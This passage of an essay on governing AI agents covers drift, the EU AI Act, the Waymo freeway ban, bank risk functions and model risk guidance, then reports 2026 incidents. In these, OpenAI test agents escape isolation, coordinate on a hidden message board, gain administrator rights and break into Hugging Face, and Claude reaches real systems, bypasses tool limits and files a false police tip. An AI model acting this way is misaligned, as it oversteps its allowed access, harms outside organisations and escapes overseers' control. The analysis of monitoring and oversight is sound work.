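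### New behaviour from unchanged code

These rules work best when someone decides to release an update on a particular date, because reviewers can compare the new version with the old one before customers use it. The dispute agent began splitting hotel claims without anyone deciding that it should, and the bank had no second version to compare with the first.

Drift can fall on either side of this line, because it can come from a model update with a release date or from a change with no set date, such as a new style of invoice.

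If the agent were high-risk, lawyers could read the hotel claim in two ways. They might argue that the system never changed, because it would probably have split the same invoice on the day the bank approved it. The fault would then be in the original assessment, whose test set happened not to contain such an invoice. Or they might argue that the system had changed in the way that matters, because it now settles claims that nobody approved it to settle.

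The first argument fits the wording of the Act better, since a substantial modification is a change *to* a system. Oddly, though, it means that a small update the provider had not planned might require a new assessment, while an agent could begin paying claims of any size without triggering the rule.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes distinguishing behaviour the provider anticipated from behaviour it did not. If an agent adapts in a way the provider foresaw, and the conformity assessment covered the risks, the change is not a substantial modification. This is sensible, but a provider could claim to have anticipated almost anything by writing that the agent "adapts its approach to each case". The paper therefore adds that a provider has to define a boundary for the agent's state at run time, because otherwise nobody can measure whether a modification has occurred.

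Providers have a reason to make that boundary wide because, as Schnurr notes, the scope of the first assessment affects how often it must be repeated. Reviewers can discourage this by demanding evidence for the whole range that a provider claims. California generally requires 50,000 miles of road testing throughout the intended domain before it grants a driverless car's first permit, and another 25,000 miles for an amendment that widens the domain. Likewise, the bank's reviewers could refuse to approve an agent for "customer disputes" if it had been tested only on small ones.

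A further gap arises when an agent takes on a new purpose by itself. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. This assumes that somebody chose the new use. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general office agent, and the agent starts ranking job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the article is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and that companies may need further guidance on who is responsible.

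A bank can avoid part of the problem by setting limits on things it can observe while the agent works, such as the total paid on each dispute, the share of cases passed to staff and the kinds of request the agent answers. The hotel claim would clearly have breached a limit of £200 per dispute, whether or not the system had "changed". The overdraft email would be harder to catch, because someone or something would have to recognise that a message about a gym payment had turned into advice about credit.

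### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

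Waymo already knew about the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reported that the cars returned to freeways in July. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

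It is hard to say which limit the cars had broken. The operational design domain in Waymo's letter included freeways and did not mention construction zones, so on that description the cars were still in approved conditions when they reached the closure. The failure was in how they drove. Manufacturers certify that they have designed their cars to respond to road situations as traffic law requires, but one illegal manoeuvre does not prove that claim about design false. The case resembles the hotel claim, where the agent was doing its approved job in a way that nobody had approved.

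The California DMV regulations would not have required a new review either. A manufacturer needs approval before it adds a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changes the hours of operation or the level of automation, removes a restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Software updates are not on the list, so a manufacturer can change how its cars drive without a new application, as long as it makes none of the listed changes.

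The DMV could act because it has a separate power to restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, so it did not have to show that Waymo had modified anything. When an approved system behaves in a new way, this kind of power is more useful than a rule about modifications, although it depends on someone noticing the behaviour.

#### Whether a good average answers a breach

Waymo's best defence is its safety record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows Waymo's crash rate per mile falling. If the cars are similarly safe on freeways, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers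 could cause more injuries than it prevents. This is a serious argument because preventing injuries is the main reason to regulate the cars.

But the average comes mostly from driving in other conditions. In January 2026, Waymo said its published comparison with human drivers covered surface streets, and it had begun offering freeway rides in California only the previous November. Good driving on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway lane.

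The absence of injuries on Route 101 is weak evidence too. Three entries without an injury are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 63% per entry, by the same calculation that produces the 3/n rule. That figure holds only if the three entries were independent, but the cars belonged to the same fleet and entered the same closure.

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers may well be safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi, but fewer crashes elsewhere do little to protect a road worker from a car that drives into a coned-off closure. The average doesn't show whether Waymo can correct a known fault either, and this was the DMV's particular concern after the fixes made earlier in the year.

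Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and nobody bans them all from freeways for it. Knowing how often human drivers do this per mile would make the order easier to judge. The comparison is imperfect because a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, can affect the whole fleet.

Waymo's record is a good reason to keep the restriction narrow, but a restriction is still needed. The DMV let the company's service on city streets continue, and will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Similarly, if the dispute agent handles small claims better than clerks do, the bank's compliance officer has good reason to leave it working on them while she stops it from settling hotel claims. Unlike the DMV, however, she has no written power to impose that restriction.

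## Why product and governance functions are kept apart, and what that separation takes for granted

The compliance officer lacks power partly because the bank is cautious. It keeps her out of the agent's daily running so that she can judge the agent without a stake in its success. Large organisations divided work this way, for good reasons, long before anyone built an agent.

### Reasons for the division

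The product team's pay and promotion depend on results such as disputes settled, so it has an interest in getting the agent released. This can distort a review even when everyone is honest. A manager who has spent a year on the agent will tend to read an ambiguous test result as a pass, while a compliance officer who gains nothing from the release is freer to ask for another test.

The conflict is worse where gains come early and losses come late. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) describes this problem in banking, where a trader can take a position that earns a little every year but very occasionally loses a fortune, and can collect bonuses until the loss arrives. Outsiders cannot easily tell these earnings from those produced by skill, and the bank's lenders have less reason to try if they expect the government to protect their money. Much of the work of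 telling them apart therefore falls to people inside the bank whose pay does not depend on the trade.

Separation also makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid losses of more than £800 million. He could hide them because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades.

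Someone who did not build a system may also notice what its builders overlooked. But they may not, as when the bank's reviewers interpreted "up to £200" the same way the product team did.

These reasons call for different degrees of separation. To prevent fraud, the bank needs only a second person's consent before money moves. An engineer from another product team could supply the fresh eyes. Only the conflict of interest requires reviewers with a different boss and different targets, and this separation also keeps reviewers furthest from the agent's daily work.

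### The three lines model

Most large firms describe the division using the *three lines model*. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, gave the model its modern form in 2020. People in first-line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks involved. People in second-line roles, such as compliance and information security, provide expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board an independent opinion on how well the firm manages its risks. For the dispute agent, the product team is the first line and the governance function covers the second and third.

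According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by the risk-software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors spread the phrase internationally from 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, used it in 2015. The institute dropped the word "defence" in 2020.

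In the IIA's 2020 text, the three lines are roles, not necessarily separate departments, and one team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. Although the lines are numbered, all three should operate at the same time. Second-line staff may report directly to the board, as some financial regulators require, but the IIA considers them never fully independent of management because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. It reserves that independence for internal audit, which answers to the board and does not give assurance on work it has recently been responsible for.

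So the product team remains responsible for the dispute agent's risks after compliance has approved it. The IIA lists monitoring among the second line's tasks, so if compliance staff look at the agent only once a year, that is the bank's choice.

The IIA's revised version, published on 8 July 2026 and aimed mainly at boards, keeps the same core. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that second-line staff should keep enough organisational separation to identify patterns and emerging risks. This is a different argument for separation, since drift may show up only in aggregate data. But someone who studies only aggregate data would probably miss the hotel claim.

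Separation also has a drawback when functions don't share information. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, warns that this makes risks spanning a whole firm harder to detect. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. In 60% of their organisations, efforts to coordinate this work had not begun or were at an early stage. Only 9% reported a mature arrangement.

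### What makes a challenge effective

A separate reviewer is useful only if her objections change something. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made effective challenge a guiding principle for American banks. According to an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), banks had trusted models that underestimated how badly losses would coincide, and too few people had independently challenged those models.

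Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". For the dispute agent, this means the reviewer loses nothing if the release is delayed, understands how an agent chooses its tools, and can make the product team fix what she finds. She needs all three, because nobody acts on the reports of an expert without influence, and a powerful committee that does not understand agents will approve whatever the product team submits.

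The 2011 guidance allowed developers and users to do some of the validation themselves, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own. The Federal Reserve judged the quality of validation partly by what the bank did about the problems reviewers found. It also expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

SR 26-2, which replaced this guidance in April 2026, keeps effective challenge and applies it from a model's development through to its monitoring in use. The Federal Reserve now holds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. The timing of validation can vary with the model's purpose and how often it changes. Banks should still assign responsibilities clearly and deal with conflicts of interest, such as those between the groups that develop and validate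 models.

It is reasonable to judge a review by its rigour rather than by where the reviewers sit, since a colleague at the next desk may be more thorough than a separate department. But rigour is harder to check. An examiner can read an organisation chart in minutes, but to judge rigour they must reread the review and work out what a better one would have found. A bank that moves its reviewers into the product team gives up the crude safeguard of separation, so it needs other evidence that they still object when they should. It could start with a record of the releases they delayed or changed.

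### Whether independent risk functions reduce risk

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence in 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was, based on factors such as whether the bank had a senior officer in charge of risk, how important that officer was and how well the board oversaw risk. They measured danger mainly by *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

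Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans and better returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. In an earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli found that high-scoring banks had entered the crisis with less exposure to mortgage-backed securities without government backing. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks.

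However, a bank's existing caution may lead it both to take fewer risks and to hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, which suggests that a bank's culture changes slowly even after a crisis. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) found that the index fell when a chief executive they classed as materialistic replaced one they did not. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole association, but they thought it very difficult to separate the two explanations.

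The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them. It also compares banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

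Neither comparison showed that the committees or the chief risk officers reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not attribute the drop to these appointments. Their result applies to banks near the two thresholds, and other parts of the law may have hidden a small effect.

The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of a risk function, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had the required committee or an executive with "risk" in the title. They could not tell from public filings whether that executive had the right experience or reported directly to the chief executive. A bank can create a post to satisfy the law and give its holder no power, and on this evidence such a post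 achieves little. What people do in these roles probably matters more than whether the roles exist. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found that banks whose boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed significantly better.

Creating a new post might even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) examined why banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. One explanation is that the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and derivatives suited that aim. Another is *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Kim Pernell, the paper's lead author, told the University of Toronto that the appointments led to more risky behaviour. The comparisons based on the Dodd-Frank Act do not support so strong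 a claim, although they cover a later period.

Approving an agent could also have a licensing effect if the product team watches it less closely once compliance has approved it. This is conjecture, since all these studies concern financial risk, not software.

### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

JPMorgan had a risk function, written limits and a separate group that reviewed models, and it still lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The trades came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders called the man who placed them the "London Whale" because of the size of his positions.

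In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Managers temporarily raised the bank's limit. Within days, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, which one of its own analysts had built and the model review group had approved. The estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

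JPMorgan's investigation, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The reviewers had noticed that the manual process was error-prone. They approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the process, but nobody checked whether it had done so.

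A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's systems recorded these breaches and alerted managers, who often raised the limit or blamed how the bank measured risk. The bank had plenty of information but nobody with both the authority and the will to make the traders stop. A live display of the dispute agent's refunds would have the same weakness if the product team could respond to every alarm by raising the threshold.

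In Britain, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. The commission still wanted independent control functions, and recommended making individual non-executive directors personally responsible for protecting them.

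This criticism fits JPMorgan well. The hotel claim adds another problem, because the people who might have objected did not know it had happened.

### The argument that approval before release is not enough

The argument has four premises:

1. The governance function assesses a description of the system.
2. Its approval holds only while the system matches that description.
3. An agent can depart from the description without a release or code change that would trigger a review.
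4. The people who see the agent's daily behaviour are not the people charged with challenging it.

If all four are true, approval before release is not enough, because an agent can do things nobody has assessed while its approval remains on file, and the people whose job is to object have no reason to check.

#### Do reviewers assess only a description?

Reviewers usually assess a sample of behaviour as well as a description. The bank's governance function added its own test cases, and American guidance encourages banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened. But a test that finds no violations covers only one version of the agent and, as the 3/n rule shows, does not rule out rare ones.

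They can also inspect some controls directly, such as the code behind a daily cap on refunds.

#### Does approval lapse when the system no longer matches?

An approval covers only what the reviewers approved, almost by definition, but some mismatches between approved and actual behaviour are harmless. No sensible reviewer would withdraw approval because the agent started writing longer emails than it did in testing. Part of an approval can also survive a serious mismatch. For example, the daily cap would still stand if the agent began splitting hotel claims.

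A bank could prevent mismatches by describing the agent so broadly that almost any behaviour fits, but the approval would then be much less useful.

#### Can an agent depart without triggering a review?

The hotel claim shows how this could happen. Credit models drift too, and banks have long managed this with monitoring and periodic reviews, so agents differ from older models in degree. But the difference is large, because an agent can combine its permitted actions in a new way on any day and repeat the combination thousands of times before the next review.

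Reviews can also miss changes that somebody did make. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, warns that controls tested in January may no longer describe the system in April if the vendor has updated its model. The bank's own release process may never have recorded that update.

#### Who sees what the agent does?

This premise is the easiest to avoid, because how a firm organises itself determines whether the people who see what the agent does are separate from those who challenge it. A bank could send the agent's logs to its compliance staff every morning, and the IIA's model would allow it. The Wolters Kluwer survey found a low level of coordination, which suggests that many firms do not share information in this way, though the survey did not ask about agents.

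The premise also assumes that somebody on the product team sees the daily behaviour, which may not be true. The dispute agent's team watches settlement numbers and costs, and cannot read most of what the agent does. When clerks did this work, a colleague or supervisor might have come across an odd refund by chance, but perhaps nobody has opened the agent's log.

#### What follows

If an agent can leave its assessed limits without triggering a review, approval alone cannot protect the bank, however the bank divides work and information among its staff. The division between product and governance functions affects how long the agent can operate outside those limits before somebody objects.

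The harm caused by that delay depends on the agent. If a fault appears at a random time between two yearly reviews and nobody notices it until the second, it will last six months on average. If the agent wrongly pays ten £540 hotel claims a month, the bank will lose about £32,400 in that time, which it may well prefer to paying for constant supervision. If fraudsters discover the fault and make 1,000 such claims a month, the bank will lose about £3.24 million. If an agent can permanently delete customers' records, even a review the next morning may be too late to prevent the loss.

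The argument is therefore strong for agents that can do serious harm between reviews. For an agent that can only draft replies for staff to send, a bank could reasonably rely on careful approval and a yearly check.

### The case for applying existing rules continuously

Some specialists accept much of this argument but still think that banks already have the framework they need. The fullest case for this view is a vendor's white paper, IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* (February 2026), which argues that agents do not require a new kind of governance. It recommends that banks apply model risk management continuously, within the three lines, and connect it with the procedures they already use for operational failures such as payment errors and system outages.

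In outline, the bank would list the dispute agent in its model inventory as a combination of language model, tools and workflow, and record how much autonomy it has, which tools it may use and how a person can override it. The bank would then assign the agent a risk tier based on how much depends on its decisions, how heavily the bank uses it and how it affects people outside the bank. The tier would determine how thoroughly the bank tests and monitors the agent, and which steps need a person's approval.

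The product team would own the agent and everything it does. Any change to its instructions, tools or language model would need an independent assessment, which would make it harder to widen the agent's role in small steps that nobody reviews. The governance function would set the thresholds for escalating problems to more senior people. It would also revalidate the agent whenever the agent's behaviour drifted or its use changed, without waiting for an annual review. Internal audit would check that all this worked in practice.

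These procedures might well have caught the hotel claim. IBM Promontory recommends comparing an agent's decisions with a benchmark, such as how people perform the same task. If the bank regularly gave experienced clerks a sample of the agent's cases, one of the clerks might point out that a £540 claim should have gone to staff. This could work even if the bank had not foreseen that an agent might split a claim, as long as the sample included such a case.

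There are practical advantages too. A bank already has the staff, committees and incident procedures, and its supervisors understand them. A separate regime for AI could duplicate them, or leave gaps where each side assumes the other is responsible. Serine, who co-founded the AI-governance vendor KLA Digital, notes that cybersecurity, privacy and supplier risk have already been brought into the three lines.

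Serine adds the condition that the three lines have to operate inside the agent's workflow. The business team must be able to say exactly where the system stops and a person decides. Compliance staff must turn words such as "oversight" into specific triggers, such as how much drift requires a review. Auditors should trace real cases from input to action and ask whether the human reviewer knew enough to disagree.

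IBM Promontory's consultants concede that initial approval and periodic review are necessary but not sufficient, and observe that most existing frameworks assume a model stays the same between reviews. The remaining disagreement, over whether continuous validation counts as a new framework, is partly about labels. But the practical change would be considerable, because a validator who responds to alerts every day needs different tools and skills from one who reads a file once a year, and the daily work takes far more staff time.

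The white paper's two use cases illustrate the framework but do not show that it works, because they do not measure its results. The case is also weaker where it relies on people to check the agent's output. IBM Promontory considers 90–95% accuracy too low for high-stakes regulated work and makes human checks mandatory for agents in the top two tiers. If the dispute agent fell into one of those tiers and the bank chose to check every case, spending one minute on each would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or the work of about 11 full-time employees. A bank could afford that, but one minute gives a reviewer little time to read 20 actions and notice a problem.

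Risk staff may want agents to help them with this work. IBM Promontory acknowledges the tension in asking staff to rely on agents while also challenging them.

JPMorgan calculated value at risk every day, so more frequent monitoring would not have solved the problem behind its losses. Even when banks apply a framework continuously, they still need people who can act on what they find.

#### What American regulators left open

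IBM Promontory's consultants expected American banks to rely on SR 11-7, which regulators withdrew two months later. Footnote 3 of its replacement, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, but states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

A bank therefore cannot treat the exclusion as permission to leave its agents ungoverned. It can manage them as IBM Promontory proposes, but it has no assurance from the guidance that this would be enough. The regulators said they made the exclusion because the technology is new and changing. They did not conclude that the existing principles fail for agents, so the exclusion is only weak evidence against IBM Promontory's view.

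Examiners may well ask about agents anyway. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and who provides effective challenge. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though regulators had issued it as guidance. The article recommends that a bank be able to name a person, rather than a committee, who is accountable for each agent it runs.

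Under IBM Promontory's division of work, that person would be in the product team, which would run the monitoring tools and carry out any containment. The compliance officer who found the three refunds could set a threshold for hotel claims and insist that the product team respond when the agent crossed it, but she would depend on that team to stop the agent.

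## What happened in 2026 when agents went beyond their limits

The bank and its compliance officer are invented, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own agents going beyond their limits. The accounts give the dates when staff noticed and when somebody stopped the agents. None of these agents was working for a customer, and most were taking tests, often with safeguards switched off. The companies' research staff therefore stand in for the product team, and their security and incident-response staff for the governance function. The match is imperfect, but as in the bank example, the question is whether a person who saw something wrong could get the agents stopped.

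### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report and acknowledged in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that weaknesses in how staff handled early warnings contributed to it.

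The first warning came in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents on separate tasks left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious scanning of the research network. They traced it to agents taking the hacking test and also found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because hacking did not seem alarming during a hacking test, and the agents carried on for another week. But the day before the alert, the agents had gained administrator rights over the internal service that hosted the message board, and nobody discovered this until 5 July.

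By then the agents had used the service so heavily that it had crashed. Responders looking into the outage found the compromise, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, but reports that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

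Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but the people in charge in July apparently had not heard about it. They treated the episode as a fault in one piece of software and repaired it. If they had known about the earlier observations, they might have concluded that these agents kept looking for ways out and would probably find another. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and built a new message board the same day.

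The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents only on 20 July, after a new alert led its investigators to stolen credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced. In the meantime the agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

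OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It missed them for different reasons. In late May, the people who saw the behaviour could not act on it, as in the last premise of the argument against relying on approval alone. On 27 June, staff whose job was to respond had most of the facts but judged them badly, so more information might not have helped much. On 7 July, OpenAI had already stopped the tests, but it had no rule about what somebody had to establish before restarting them.

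#### How far outsiders checked this account

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days in total, according to a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

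But the investigators were studying how the agents behaved and reasoned, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, notes that OpenAI itself had defined those dates as the period of the incident. That week was enough for the investigators to follow about 1,200 agents, but it excludes the late May sighting, the advice of 27 June and most of the first response in July.

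OpenAI's own account is the main evidence of what its staff knew and decided. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI's account is probably reliable about the dates, since it includes several facts that embarrass the company, but it hardly discusses the reasons for each decision. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signs.

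### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies cover reporting, stopping and restarting. The company is drawing up a severity scale that defines which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond to each. These include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which are roughly what the internal team saw in May.

Monitoring software now scans agents' written reasoning and actions during tests and training, and notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to send each notice within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

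The response plan will also specify which teams must take part and who may make decisions such as pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. Much of this was still under development in August.

The 30-minute rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the agents kept going because nobody had shown that they needed to stop. Staff must now pause a run unless they can show that the alert is mistaken. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew it was genuine, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run.

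That assumes the alert would have been rated among the most serious. Someone might reasonably have rated network scanning during a hacking test as low severity, in which case the rule would not have applied. Much therefore depends on the severity scale and who can change it. JPMorgan also had limits, but its managers often raised them when traders exceeded them. OpenAI pages a group that includes research staff, and a pause delays their work.

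Half an hour is quick by the standards of most companies, and fairly quick compared with the agents, which took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator control across several groups of servers. But somebody has to respond to the alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody does, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

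OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, an alert had already reached security staff two weeks before the break-in. The page would have been useful only if a rule had also required them to act on it.

The right to stop an agent is also of little use to someone who does not know where it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind the attack had ended. Six days later, they found another version still in use and shut it down. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests across the organisation.

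In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to pause at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. This is only one case, and the attack must have made a pause easier to accept, but it is some evidence that companies find it easier to pause when they have written down the conditions for doing so in advance.

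OpenAI did weaken one part of its structure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that in July the company had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for this framework, a move it described as streamlining before a possible stock-market listing. The change cannot explain why staff missed the warnings of May and June, which came earlier, but it does raise the question of who will now provide effective challenge. OpenAI points to an internal group of safety leaders, which makes recommendations to management, and to a committee of its foundation's board. Both have reviewed the remedies.

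### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three. The worst incident exposed several hundred rows of data from a company's live database.

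All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

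Anthropic says that it or Irregular could have checked every connection before the tests, watched the logs during them, or read more of the transcripts afterwards. The two companies had divided the work, and neither made sure that the environment was sealed. This was a failure of separation of a sort, but it differed from what happened at OpenAI in May because nobody at either company had a warning that the other needed.

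Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own role more frankly. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored many of its internal agents but had overlooked evaluations in its security work, particularly those run by third parties. For most of these, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

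Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution, and run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise when the agent leaves its scope. They should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, the description is false and gives the agent no rule to follow.

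#### The second review

The July review relied on an automated search that missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. They found a fourth incident in it, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than its hacking tests had produced, and reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as serious.

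Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task and tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the internet was real. It regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

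When investigating their incidents, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic first found a real technical fault that they could fix quickly. OpenAI's leaders resumed the tests after the fix. Anthropic kept investigating and found a second problem, which sealing the environment would not have fixed.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the arrangement at OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms would let METR examine how the company made its decisions as well as what Claude did.

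### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases, which it considered much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

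One case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

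Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A false witness statement is arguably destructive, but the instructions did not make that clear. Whoever wrote them had considered how an agent might do damage on a website but missed this possibility, much as the bank's reviewers missed the possibility of three refunds on one claim. The omission would not have mattered if the agent could only read pages and not submit anything, but such an agent would have been of little use for testing how well a model completes tasks online.

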